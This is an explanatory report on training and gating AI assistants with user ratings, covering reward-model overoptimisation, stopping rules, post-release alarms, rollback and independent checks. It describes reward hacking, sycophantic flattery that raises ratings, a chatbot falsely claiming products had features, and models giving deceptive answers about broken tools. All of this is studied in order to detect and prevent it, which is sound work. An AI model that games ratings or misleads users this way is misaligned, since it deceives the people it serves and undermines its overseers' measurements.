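Checking categories separately takes far more ratings than most products collect. Suppose a team has six categories, plans to test 80 edits, and wants every estimated thumbs-up rate to be within 5 points of the truth throughout the run, with 95% confidence. Hamm and Zhang's formula requires about 2,250 ratings per category for each version, or 27,000 to compare two versions for one edit. If users rate 0.6% of answers, the team needs 4.5 million answers to collect that many ratings. Even then, with a tolerance of 5 points, a category's thumbs-up rate could fall 15 points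 below its starting level without violating the guarantee.

The formula assumes the worst case, so a team could use fewer ratings if it accepted a weaker guarantee. Hamm and Zhang did this in their experiments with Qwen3-4B, using 100 questions per category and a margin too small for the theorem to apply. When they enforced the full conditions in simulation with only 100 questions, the gate accepted one edit in 18,000 runs.

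Groups of users can also be categories. If the 50 blind customers whose screen readers garbled the new tables had been their own category, its average rating would have dropped from five stars to one, and almost any check would have rejected the edit.

Smaller losses take more ratings to detect. To catch a drop of 0.2 stars within one group 80% of the time, at the 5% significance level, a team needs about 310 ratings from that group for each version. If the group provides 5% of all ratings, the team needs about 6,200 ratings in total for each version. With only ten ratings from the group, the test will probably miss a drop this small, so a non-significant result doesn't show that there wasn't one.

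The team also has to know which groups to check, and checking more of them creates more false alarms. If it tests 20 groups separately at the 5% level, a harmless edit has a 64% chance of appearing to hurt at least one. Stricter tests would prevent most of these false alarms but would also miss more real losses in small groups.

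## When should a system stop learning from ratings?

A gate like PACE stops testing an edit once the evidence is strong enough. A team may also need to stop the whole improvement process before further learning raises ratings but lowers true quality.

Suppose customers give a support assistant low ratings because its answers skip steps. It learns to write fuller answers, and both ratings and quality go up. Each extra paragraph or friendly remark still raises ratings a little, so the answers keep growing until few people will read the warning to back up their data. Most customers never notice the problem and keep giving good ratings. The assistant was at its best partway through this process, and researchers call training past that point overoptimisation.

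### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every version would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model instead and treated its score as true quality. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then trained a language model to score well on one of the smaller models.

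To describe how far training had moved the language model, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL = average of log(probability of an answer after training ÷ its probability before training).

The average is over the trained model's own answers, and an unchanged model has a KL of 0. A KL of 20 means training made a typical answer from the trained model about half a billion times more likely. Small changes multiply over a long answer, so in an answer of 200 words this takes only about a 10% rise in the probability of each word.

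The researchers defined the distance from the starting model as d = √KL. With reinforcement learning, the change in the true score closely followed

R = d × (α − β × log d),

where α reflects how much the model gains early on and β how quickly the reward model's errors eat into the gain. Setting the slope of this curve to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The table uses made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4.

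| Distance (d) | KL | Change in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | +1.45 |
| 4.5 (the peak) | 20 | +1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | +1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

Under the formula, stopping too early loses less of the gain than stopping too late, whatever the values of α and β. A model that stops at half the best distance keeps 85% of the largest possible gain, while one that goes to twice the best distance keeps 61%. At about 2.7 times the best distance, no gain is left.

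Larger reward models and more training comparisons made the decline milder. In these experiments, the usual KL penalty worked like stopping earlier and did not improve the true score at a given KL distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Later work found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to training methods that don't use a separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where the reward came from a checklist for medical answers, the true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then fell, while the measured score kept climbing to 72%. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a case with no peak, in which a legal model was trained on a reward for surface features of its answers. The measured reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7,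 but the true reward stayed near zero, so stopping earlier would not have helped.

Training on user ratings can reduce quality because the reward model mispredicts the ratings or because the ratings are a poor measure of quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cover only prediction errors. Even a reward model that predicted ratings perfectly would teach a chatbot to flatter users who rate flattery highly.

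### How far does more feedback let a system go?

Collecting more feedback moves the peak, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that, in a simplified model of training, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K),

where M is the number of comparisons people have made between answers and K is the limit on KL. They recommend letting K grow in line with log M, because a smaller limit wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million only doubles log M, from 6.9 to 13.8. The sensible limit on KL then roughly doubles, and the attainable gain rises by about 41%.

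The formula also fitted the results well in experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. But any errors in the comparisons in those experiments were random. If people consistently prefer the wrong answer, the formula describes how much a system can gain in popularity rather than correctness.

A team can do better by collecting new feedback on each new version, because the old reward model learned from the old version's answers and may misjudge new kinds of answer. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β × d × log k to the final score. In the example above, one round of distance 8 gains 1.35 points, but four rounds of distance 2 would gain 4 × 1.45, or about 5.8. This assumes that each new reward model is as reliable around its own starting point as the first was.

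Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested iterated RLHF on small models over four rounds, again with a larger reward model in place of people. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round, and keeping the feedback from all earlier rounds helped a lot. For most methods, the gains diminished after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. Restarting each round from the original model was the most robust choice, although it limited how far the model could improve. Models that continued from a later version often failed to recover from a bad early round.

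### A stopping rule with a guarantee

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a rule that stops training before true quality can fall. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.) To use the rule, the team has to supply a limit on how wrong the measured reward might be.

A system's behaviour can be written as a long list of numbers that show how often it takes each action in each situation. A reward is a list of the same length, giving the points for each action in each situation. Two rewards can be pictured as arrows with an angle θ between them. At 0° they rank all behaviours identically, and at 90° a gain on one doesn't predict a gain or loss on the other. The team has to specify how large the angle between the training reward and the true reward could be.

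For each training step, the rule calculates

gain in measured reward ÷ size of the change in behaviour

and halts before the first step where this falls below sin θ times the steepest possible rate.

The example of a walker heading north with a slightly faulty compass illustrates why. If the compass is off by at most 30°, walking exactly where it points always makes some progress north. But if obstacles force the walker more than 60° away from where it points, the walker could be moving southward. There are obstacles in training too, because a system can't take an action more than 100% of the time. Once it has exhausted the most direct ways to raise the measured reward, it has to use less direct ones.

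Suppose five successive steps gain 95%, 80%, 60%, 45% and 20% of the steepest possible rate. With θ at 30°, sin θ is 0.5 and training stops after three steps. With θ at 45° it stops after two, and with θ at 10° it completes all five. (The pseudocode printed in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round, so anyone implementing the rule should follow the theorem.)

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial worlds, such as grids that a program has to cross. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. With it, that never happened, but an average of 10% to 44% of the reward was lost, depending on the type of world. The rule stops learning as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall, even though most would have kept rising.

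If the team chooses too small an angle, the guarantee no longer holds and the result can be as bad as having no rule. Nobody knows the right angle for thumbs-up clicks on a chatbot. Past agreement between ratings and quality is a poor guide, because the angle has to cover behaviour that the system hasn't tried yet, such as the goodbyes that got hearts for Meta's chatbot. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgement or another expensive measure of the true reward. The rule also needs an estimate of how often the system takes every action in every situation, which for a chatbot means every possible reply to every possible conversation.

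### Why ratings alone can't show when to stop

A rule that uses only ratings cannot reliably determine when a system should stop learning from them. Two assistants' average ratings could rise identically, from 4.0 stars in January to 4.6 in June, while one becomes more accurate every month and the other stops improving in March and becomes more flattering instead. The rule would have to stop both in the same month, which would be wrong for at least one of them. Collecting more ratings or using a more sophisticated formula would not solve this problem.

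A rule that stops training when ratings level off would let an assistant keep learning to flatter users for as long as flattery raised its ratings. The rule would also stop an honest assistant that had run out of ways to improve, but that does no harm.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, show exactly where the missing information enters. They studied systems that write several answers to a question and use a reward model to choose one. Under fairly general conditions, as the system relies more heavily on the reward model, true quality either moves steadily in one direction or turns once. For a method that favours high-scoring answers without always taking the top one, the turning point comes where

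Cov(true quality, measured score) = 0

among the answers the system is choosing. Up to a peak, higher-scoring answers are still better on average, and beyond it they are worse. Finding that point requires true quality scores for a sample of answers. If a team used the measured score in their place, it would be calculating the covariance of the score with itself, which is positive whenever the scores differ. The calculation would never tell the team to stop.

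Khalaf and colleagues note that true quality may fall at first and then recover, so a team that stops learning from ratings when quality first drops can stop too soon.

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that ends a training run after two successive falls in its score on outside tests and keeps the best version saved so far. On a simulated computing platform with a mixture of healthy runs and runs that overoptimised, the rule caught 99% of the bad runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. A competing rule, which stopped runs when the training loss (the quantity that training directly reduces) plateaued, caught 38% of the bad runs and stopped 25% of the healthy ones.

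These figures depend on training curves that the researchers designed, with the loss levelling off at about the same time in both kinds of run. They support using a separate test, but they don't show how well the rule would work in practice. Noise would be a problem with small tests, because three successive noisy scores come out in falling order one time in six even if true quality isn't changing. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) provides some evidence from real training. It used a detector of overoptimisation to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to one trained with a KL penalty.

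### A year of nightly lessons

Most of these experiments follow a single training run. *Learning through Discernment* reports what happened when small models kept learning every night for weeks or months. Its author, Sirisilp Kongsilp, ran 127 simulated "lives", most lasting two weeks and some a year.

In most runs, a model with 0.6 billion parameters handled 30 requests each day in WebShop, a simulated online shop. A simulated user reacted to each attempt, and a judge chose which attempts the model should learn from. Each night, training adjusted a small add-on to the model's weights. Regular tests, scored from 0 to 100, measured the model's performance on 50 shopping requests that it never learned from.

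The first experiment compared four judges with no learning at all.

| Judge | Basis for choosing lessons | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The shop's own score for the purchase | 63 |
| Stated verdict | The verdict the simulated user meant to give, read without error | 42 |
| Self | The model's opinion of its own work | 27 |
| Both | The model's opinion after hearing the user | 23 |
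| None | No learning | 14 |

After a week, the models that judged themselves had averaged 55, not far behind the oracle's 62, but all of them then declined. Stopping on day 7 would have kept most of the gain, but this was visible only in the exams, not in the models' own judgements. When Kongsilp let five models that also received the user's feedback continue for a year, their average peaked at 52 around day 6, returned to its starting level by day 14 and ended at 5. A model with the oracle as judge finished the year at 61. Three other designs for the add-on, including some meant to protect earlier learning, didn't prevent the decline.

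The model learned a simple skill, which was to complete a purchase. Before learning, it bought something in only 19% of its exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks with the oracle, it bought something in 99%, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. A model that "collapsed" had stopped buying. Subtler skills may build up and decay differently.

### When thanks means failure

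The fifth judge, which Kongsilp calls the "sense", was a separate model that read the request and the user's reaction but not the result. It stayed the same throughout each life, so the learning model couldn't change how it was judged. Kongsilp built three versions.

The first had learned from one dataset of users' reactions, and its models averaged 40 on day 14. The simulated users in that experiment were unusually direct and said whether the purchase was right or wrong.

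For the second version, Kongsilp made the users more like real people. Some thanked the assistant politely after a failure and left. One shopper wanted loafers, and the model bought nothing. The shopper thanked it warmly for trying, and the sense gave the attempt full marks with 92% confidence. On their first night, three of the five models learned from between one and three of these politely received failures. They scored between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered. The other two reached 55 and 57.

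A larger model might not solve this. The 32-billion-parameter model that helped train the sense wrote politely unhappy reactions, then mistook half of them for approval.

The third version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. If it wasn't, the system abstained, meaning the model learned nothing from that attempt. On reactions recorded in the previous experiment, the new version misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, compared with 15.8% for its predecessor. Four of its five models scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the oracle's 63. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night. Kongsilp designed this version after seeing the earlier failure, and its instructions included an example almost identical to one of the give-ups, so it might make more mistakes with real users.

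### What abstention costs

Abstention helps most when a system still fails at most of its tasks. Suppose it attempts 30 tasks a day and succeeds at six. A lenient reader that accepts 70% of the successes and 16% of the failures will collect about four good lessons and four bad ones a day. A strict reader that accepts 59% of the successes and 1% of the failures will collect three or four good lessons a day and one bad one every four days. If the system already succeeded at 27 of the 30 tasks, more than 97% of even the lenient reader's lessons would be good.

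The strict reader loses few lessons in this example, but clear approval was rare in Kongsilp's experiment. The third version of the sense allowed about two lessons a day, against more than 20 for the oracle, and the model learned from only 10% to 13% of its successful attempts. The four models that had done well at two weeks fell to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and between 9 and 22 by day 60. Very few of their lessons had been wrong. Too few lessons may have caused the decline, but models with the first version had held their gains for two weeks on even fewer. Running the oracle with only two lessons a day would help show whether the shortage was the cause.

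Abstention also doesn't help when users are clear, sincere and mistaken. Kongsilp moved the third version to τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service in which the customer can't see the company's database, so an agent could fail to cancel a flight and still receive sincere thanks. The sense read these reactions correctly, but 80% of the resulting lessons were failures. Over 30 days, the share of exam tasks that a 1.7-billion-parameter model completed fell from 23% to 4%.

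Even correct lessons caused trouble there. With the oracle as judge, the same model's score fell from 23% to 13%. About three-quarters of its lessons came from airline tasks, which were easier for it, and it got much worse at telephone support, which it never practised. The experiment had only three lives of each kind and none without learning, so these declines are less certain than the ones in the shop. They suggest that a team should check which tasks the lessons come from, as well as whether they are right. Abstention can worsen the imbalance if people give clear verdicts on some tasks and vague ones on others.

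Across 97 of the two-week lives in the shop, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (correlation −0.81). This figure overstates the effect of bad lessons, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures. The correlation weakens to −0.61 when the oracle's models are left out.

The first night gives cleaner evidence because the models all started at about the same level. Seven of the 20 models that learned through the sense took in a failure that night, and six of those seven finished with a score of 3 or less. Only one of the other 13 finished below 28, and it had never learned anything. A system that starts with few lessons therefore needs its strictest checks at the beginning.

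### Alarms after release

A gate will sometimes accept a bad edit, and edits that work separately can clash. Costa suggests an optional alarm for sudden drops in ratings after an edit passes the gate. One method Costa names is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for quality control.

CUSUM adds up small shortfalls that would look unremarkable on any one day. Suppose an assistant normally averages 4.20 stars and gets 100 ratings a day. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one star, the daily average has a standard error of 0.10. To detect a lasting fall of 0.10 stars, the team allows half that much slack and calculates

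today's sum = the larger of 0 and (yesterday's sum + 4.15 − today's average).

The alarm goes off when the sum passes 0.50.

| Day | Average rating | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.22 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.17 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.05 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 4.10 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 4.12 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 3.95 | 0.53 (alarm) |

A rule that reacted only to a single day below 3.90 would have missed this decline.

SAS, a statistical software company, describes choosing the slack and the threshold by the average run length, which is the expected number of samples before an alarm. This number should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. With the settings above and normally distributed averages, the chart gives a false alarm about once every 940 days and detects a fall of 0.10 stars after about ten days on average. The single-day rule gives false alarms slightly more often and takes about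 44 days to detect the same fall.

After a risky edit, a team can start the sum partway to the threshold so that an immediate drop triggers the alarm sooner. According to the documentation for JMP, another statistics program, this "head start" has little effect on how long the sum runs before a false alarm.

The chart needs many ratings. If users rate 0.6% of answers, getting 100 ratings a day requires nearly 17,000 answers a day. The chart's baseline involves the same trade-off as the anchors in TAME. Resetting it every month can hide a slow decline, but keeping it fixed causes false alarms when the mix of customers changes.

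An alarm for falling ratings would not have gone off when Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye, because hearts were rising. A second alarm for unexpected rises would have given someone a reason to look. If an edit that only changes the tone of the answers raises ratings by a quarter of a star, a person should read some conversations before treating it as an improvement. Both alarms would still miss an edit that made answers slightly less accurate but more charming and left the average rating unchanged.

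### Going back to a saved version

Once an alarm goes off, the team has to decide how far back to go. Costa's prototype can mark a version as good, return to it when ratings fall and keep a copy of the faulty one for study. But if a problem takes ten days to trigger an alarm, a system that releases a new version every five hours could have gone through 48 versions by then. The last day on which the sum in the CUSUM chart was zero is a reasonable estimate of when the decline began. In the table that is day 2, so the team would start by examining what changed between days 2 and 3.

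Restoring a model's old instructions or weights may not be enough if the team keeps the bad lessons, because the model may learn the same mistake from them again. In Kongsilp's 60-day experiment, a collapsed model stayed at zero throughout, partly because it replayed its bad lessons every night. A team therefore needs to save the lessons, memories and reward model with each version and restore them together. Wolf and colleagues had trouble recovering from an early bad round, which is another reason to return to a clean version instead of trying to train the fault away.

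Rollback can also recover the best version of a system that has slowly declined. Saved copies of Kongsilp's four successful models from day 14 would have preserved scores of 53 to 60 that were mostly lost by day 60. Choosing day 14 depended on the exams, because the lessons showed no sign of the decline.

### Limiting the total change

A team that can't tell when ratings begin to mislead can limit how much the system changes before someone reviews it. The limit can be a maximum KL divergence from a version that people have checked, if the system updates its weights, or a maximum number of changed words, if it updates its instructions.

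As with the anchors in TAME, the limit must be measured from a fixed version of the system, not from the previous night's version. Suppose a system may move by a KL of 0.01 each night, which is a distance of 0.1 (the square root of KL). If it keeps moving in the same direction and the distances add up, as Gao and colleagues assumed for repeated rounds, then 100 nightly changes that each looked harmless will take it a distance of 10. That is a KL of 100, well past the peak in the earlier example.

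Even a strict size limit won't stop every harmful change. Gao and colleagues point out that a very small, well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour substantially. One new line telling an assistant never to mention failed bookings would use very little of a word limit.

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also limits the direction of weight changes. With ordinary training, the true reward peaked at 0.505 and fell to zero after two passes through the data, while the measured reward quickly reached about 0.9. Allowing the weights to move only in directions taken from a trusted training run delayed this. The tightest version, which allowed a single direction, didn't reach that level of measured reward within 400 steps, but it left the model less room to learn. To use this method, a team would first need a training run it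 had good reason to trust.

Costa's system counts the total size of its accepted edits to decide when to train them into the model's weights. A team could use the same counter to trigger a review, and reset it only after comparing the new version with the last reviewed version, using a measure other than ratings.

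## What has to be checked besides the ratings?

A team can measure its ratings very precisely and still keep the wrong edits. Imagine an edit that makes a support assistant more flattering and a little less careful. The carelessness lowers true quality by 0.1 stars, but the flattery adds 0.2 stars to what users give, so ratings rise by 0.1. (A flattery bonus of 0.2 isn't extreme, since the chatbot that took people's side in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues gained the equivalent of about 0.3 stars.)

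The table gives the chance that Costa's gate would accept this edit, and the chance that it would accept an equally careless edit that doesn't flatter. The figures are calculated from the gate's rule, assuming a standard deviation of one star, and are not experimental results.

| Ratings in each window | Careless and flattering | Careless only |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13% | 2% |
| 500 | 47% | less than 0.1% |
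| 5,000 | 99% | practically zero |

Collecting more ratings helps the team reject the edit that is only careless, but makes it almost certain to accept the one that also flatters. A stricter test doesn't help much. With 5,000 ratings per window, the flattering edit would still pass 95% of the time at the 0.045% level, the threshold for the tenth test under the whole-run error budget. The team therefore has to base the gate partly on information that flattery can't change.

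### Checking what happened

Some tasks leave a record that can be checked. A restaurant's reservation system, for example, shows whether a customer has a table, regardless of what the assistant told them. It also provides a result for every customer, including those who never leave a rating. If an edit lowers the share of successful bookings from 90% to 87%, a test at the 5% level needs about 1,400 requests for each version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Collecting that many ratings for each version would take about 470,000 answers in total if users rated 0.6% of them.

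Developers can also check for false claims of success before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test in which the model had to work with broken browsing tools. An earlier model, o3, gave deceptive answers 61% of the time, compared with 11% for the reasoning version of GPT-5, which OpenAI had rewarded for admitting that it couldn't do a task. Because the testers knew that the tools were broken, they could catch confident answers that would fool a user.

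Records can be wrong, though. *AskALCF*, which describes a support system for supercomputer users, reports a review of 2,211 support tickets in which 18% of those marked complete hadn't been resolved. Another 319 had been resolved but never marked complete. If a gate counted completed tickets, it would reward an edit that got tickets closed sooner, whether or not the problems were solved.

The team also has to choose the denominator for the success rate. The booking assistant that learned to talk people out of booking would have an excellent success rate if the team counted only attempted bookings. Counting everyone who asked for a table would reveal the problem. Some questions can't be answered from a company's database, such as whether someone was right to apologise to a sister.

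### Asking users later

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of delaying feedback until users know the outcome, using chatbots that advised shoppers. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the shopper had to ask about them. During training, a language model played the shopper and chose the better of two conversations. In one version it chose immediately, and in the other it first learned whether the product it had picked met its requirements.

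When the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the benefit to the shopper fell. In one example, it told a shopper that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that none of the televisions had it.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one chatbot or the other. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers had found out whether the product met their requirements. The benefit score was −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for buying a suitable one, with 1 for the cheapest.

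| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are nearly the same for the two chatbots, and slightly higher for the worse one. The second ratings differ by more than a star. A gate could detect a difference that large 80% of the time with only about 20 delayed ratings for each version.

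Waiting for the outcome was unusually easy in the experiment because the products were imaginary and participants learned the result in the same session. Someone who takes career advice may not know for a year whether it was good, and a system that releases a new version every five hours can't wait that long. Liang and colleagues suggest having a model simulate the outcome instead. They argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to mislead, provided the simulator doesn't see what the chatbot told the user. That is plausible, but it is much easier to simulate whether a television has 8K resolution than how a career turns out.

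Even the delayed ratings missed some losses. Participants who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating, so a chatbot wouldn't have lost stars for wrongly putting them off a suitable product. People who answer a survey a month later are also self-selected, just like people who click a thumbs-up. A team should invite a random sample of users and track how many users of each version reply.

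### Reading a random sample

Experts can look for faults that users don't notice. They should read conversations drawn at random from the whole product, most of which nobody has rated. They shouldn't see the user's rating or know which version wrote the answers, because a reviewer who built the new version may see an improvement simply because they expect one. They also need to see the tool logs, since a false "your table is booked" looks the same as a true one in the transcript.

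A random sample of 300 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one with a fault that occurs in 1% of conversations. Comparing two versions takes more work. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting that an edit has raised the rate of a fault from 5% to 10%, experts would have to read about 340 conversations from each version. At ten minutes per conversation, that is more than 110 hours for one edit. Few teams could do this for every edit, but they could audit a month's accepted edits together.

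A team can also test a candidate model on sampled conversations before any customer sees it. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), software takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write another. Automatic graders then check for bad behaviour. This method lets a team compare both models on the same real requests, which live ratings usually don't allow.

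OpenAI used the method to predict how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour would occur after release. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might come out as 15 or about 7, though some errors were far larger. The models also seldom classified replayed conversations as tests. GPT-5.2 did so for 5.1% of them, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost all conventional tests. But the method can't measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. It also replays only a single answer, so it may miss manipulation that develops over a long conversation.

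### Measures that can block an edit

OpenAI released its GPT-4o update after giving good user metrics more weight than testers' doubts. In May 2025, it promised to change how it approves launches. Hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems would be reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test results were good. OpenAI would also add sycophancy tests to the approval process, give hands-on testing more weight, and offer some models first to volunteers who wanted to give feedback. It promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

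OpenAI has since published some of these measurements. On a fixed set of messages, the standard version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In a random sample of answers from early A/B tests, OpenAI also found that sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The GPT-4o test lacked this kind of evidence, which doesn't depend on whether users liked the answers.

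OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. If the same grader produced the published sycophancy results, they may overstate the improvement, because a model can learn to satisfy a grader without becoming less sycophantic. A team that trains on one measure should use a different one to decide whether an update passes.

Later tests covered more kinds of harm. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an October update, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, that reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%. With GPT-5.1 in November, OpenAI added mental health and emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company now tests these areas in long conversations with simulated users, and Astra had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely.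 The alignment tests could block the model, but OpenAI introduced them with the model's hacking abilities in mind. The published scores are evidence that OpenAI measures sycophancy, but outsiders can't tell from them how severe sycophancy would have to be to stop a launch.

The power to block matters because a weighted total lets a gain on one measure offset a loss on another. If a gate adds ratings and accuracy together, a large enough rise in ratings will make up for any number of wrong answers. With a blocking measure, the gate rejects any edit that falls below a set level of accuracy, however much it raises ratings.

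A single overall figure can also hide a decline in one area, as average accuracy did in the TAME experiments. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an Anthropic study that used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in Claude's replies to people seeking personal guidance. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

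### Letting an AI do the checking

An AI judge can read far more conversations than experts can, and most of the large-scale measurements above depend on one. But judges have their own biases. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that some rated polished answers above corrected ones, and in experiments by Williams and colleagues, screening training data with a judge sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

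Answer length can also inflate scores. HealthBench Professional scores medical answers against a list of criteria, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. GPT-5.5 scored 57.2 with answers that averaged 3,818 characters. OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowers the score to 51.8. A self-improving system that uses the uncorrected score to decide which changes to keep could appear to improve just by writing longer answers.

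People are an imperfect standard for checking the judge. When OpenAI asked people to verify claims that its automatic fact-checker had assessed for GPT-5, they agreed with the fact-checker 75% of the time. In the disagreements, the researchers found that the fact-checker tended to catch more real errors than the people did. A team should therefore examine some disagreements before deciding which side to trust.

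Asking the judge how confident it is doesn't solve the problem. In *AskALCF*, the judge's confidence was often highest on cases where it merely agreed with the system's existing rules. The judge helped most when the rules had little evidence and it could search the documentation for more. A judge that can open the reservation system is likely to be more useful than one that can only read the conversation.

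### How AskALCF tests an edit

*AskALCF* combines several of these checks. Argonne National Laboratory in the United States runs the system, one part of which diagnoses whether a bad answer came from missing documentation, a failed search, poor instructions, the model itself or a broken tool. The researchers used expert feedback to improve this part.

Three scientists reviewed answers from the live service, with a fourth to settle disagreements. They corrected wrong diagnoses and explained the errors, so the developers could see which rule needed to change. If a reviewer left an item blank, the system recorded it as uncertain rather than approved. The resulting 150 expert judgements became a reference that nobody could alter to suit an edit.

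For each edit, a person named in advance the cases it should fix and the cases it should leave alone. The team kept the edit only if the first group improved and the second stayed stable. It accepted three of the 12 proposed edits. The system's agreement with the experts rose from 108 to 123 of the 150 cases. On the 52 cases that the developers hadn't used to design or choose edits, agreement rose from 35 to 40.

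The gain on those 52 cases is encouraging but small. It would just pass the exact test used in SAGE if the edits fixed five cases and broke none (p = 0.03), but not if they fixed six and broke one (p = 0.06). Also, about two-thirds of the reference cases had a label from only one expert.

The team measured how much the results vary on their own by rewording an instruction without altering its meaning, which it called a "null edit". Of 171 diagnoses, 9 changed in one run and 11 in another.

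The researchers also tested whether a diagnosis could lead to a better assistant. The assistant often asked users for more details when it already had enough information, so the team rewrote its instructions and tried them on 288 real questions. With GPT-5.6, the number of answers that asked for more details fell from 68 to 37, but the number that failed to ask when they should have rose from 17 to 24. Users who dislike being questioned might have rated the new version higher. The team found the increase in failures to ask only because it had measured those too.

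With the other model tested, rerunning the old instructions lowered the count from 145 questions to 128, and the new instructions lowered it to 101. The edit therefore removed only 27 more questions than rerunning the unchanged system did, although a comparison with the first run would have suggested 44.

People must approve every change to *AskALCF*'s documentation before it reaches users, and no change had completed that process when the paper appeared. The paper's results are therefore evidence about how to test edits, and don't show that the live service got better.

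### What ratings are still good for

Experts and users sometimes want different things. A supercomputer specialist may prefer a complete explanation, while someone whose computing job crashed an hour before a deadline wants one command that works. If experts alone decided which edits to keep, the assistant could keep improving by their standards while becoming more annoying to use.

Users also bring problems that testers don't think of. OpenAI considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means something went wrong, and it relies on real use to reveal subtle changes in tone or style. *AskALCF* builds its test questions from real requests for a similar reason. Questions written from the documentation tend to be ones the documentation already answers, so they rarely expose what is missing.

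These are good reasons to use ratings for finding problems, which is less demanding than deciding which edits to keep. OpenAI does this with conversations in which ChatGPT users flagged a possible factual error. It gives the same conversations to a new model and uses a separate fact-check to determine whether the model repeats the reported error or makes any other.

A bad rating does much less damage when it is used only to choose which conversations to review. If a user marks a correct answer as wrong, a reviewer wastes a few minutes, whereas the assistant may stop giving that answer to everyone if the rating helps to decide an edit. With the hundred planted ratings about a medicine, reviewers would read the conversations and could see that the answers were fine. The ratings don't have to represent all users, since one accurate complaint is enough to reveal a fault. But users won't report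 failures that please them, so reviewers also need the random sample.

An edit that lowers ratings should go to a person, who can read some conversations and find out what users miss. Rejecting every such edit automatically would protect flattery that had already been accepted. For example, removing the flattering edit from the start of this section would raise true quality by 0.1 stars but lower ratings by 0.1, so the removal would be rejected. Ratings can reasonably decide matters of taste, such as whether customers prefer a formal or a friendly greeting, as long as accuracy and the other blocking measures hold steady.
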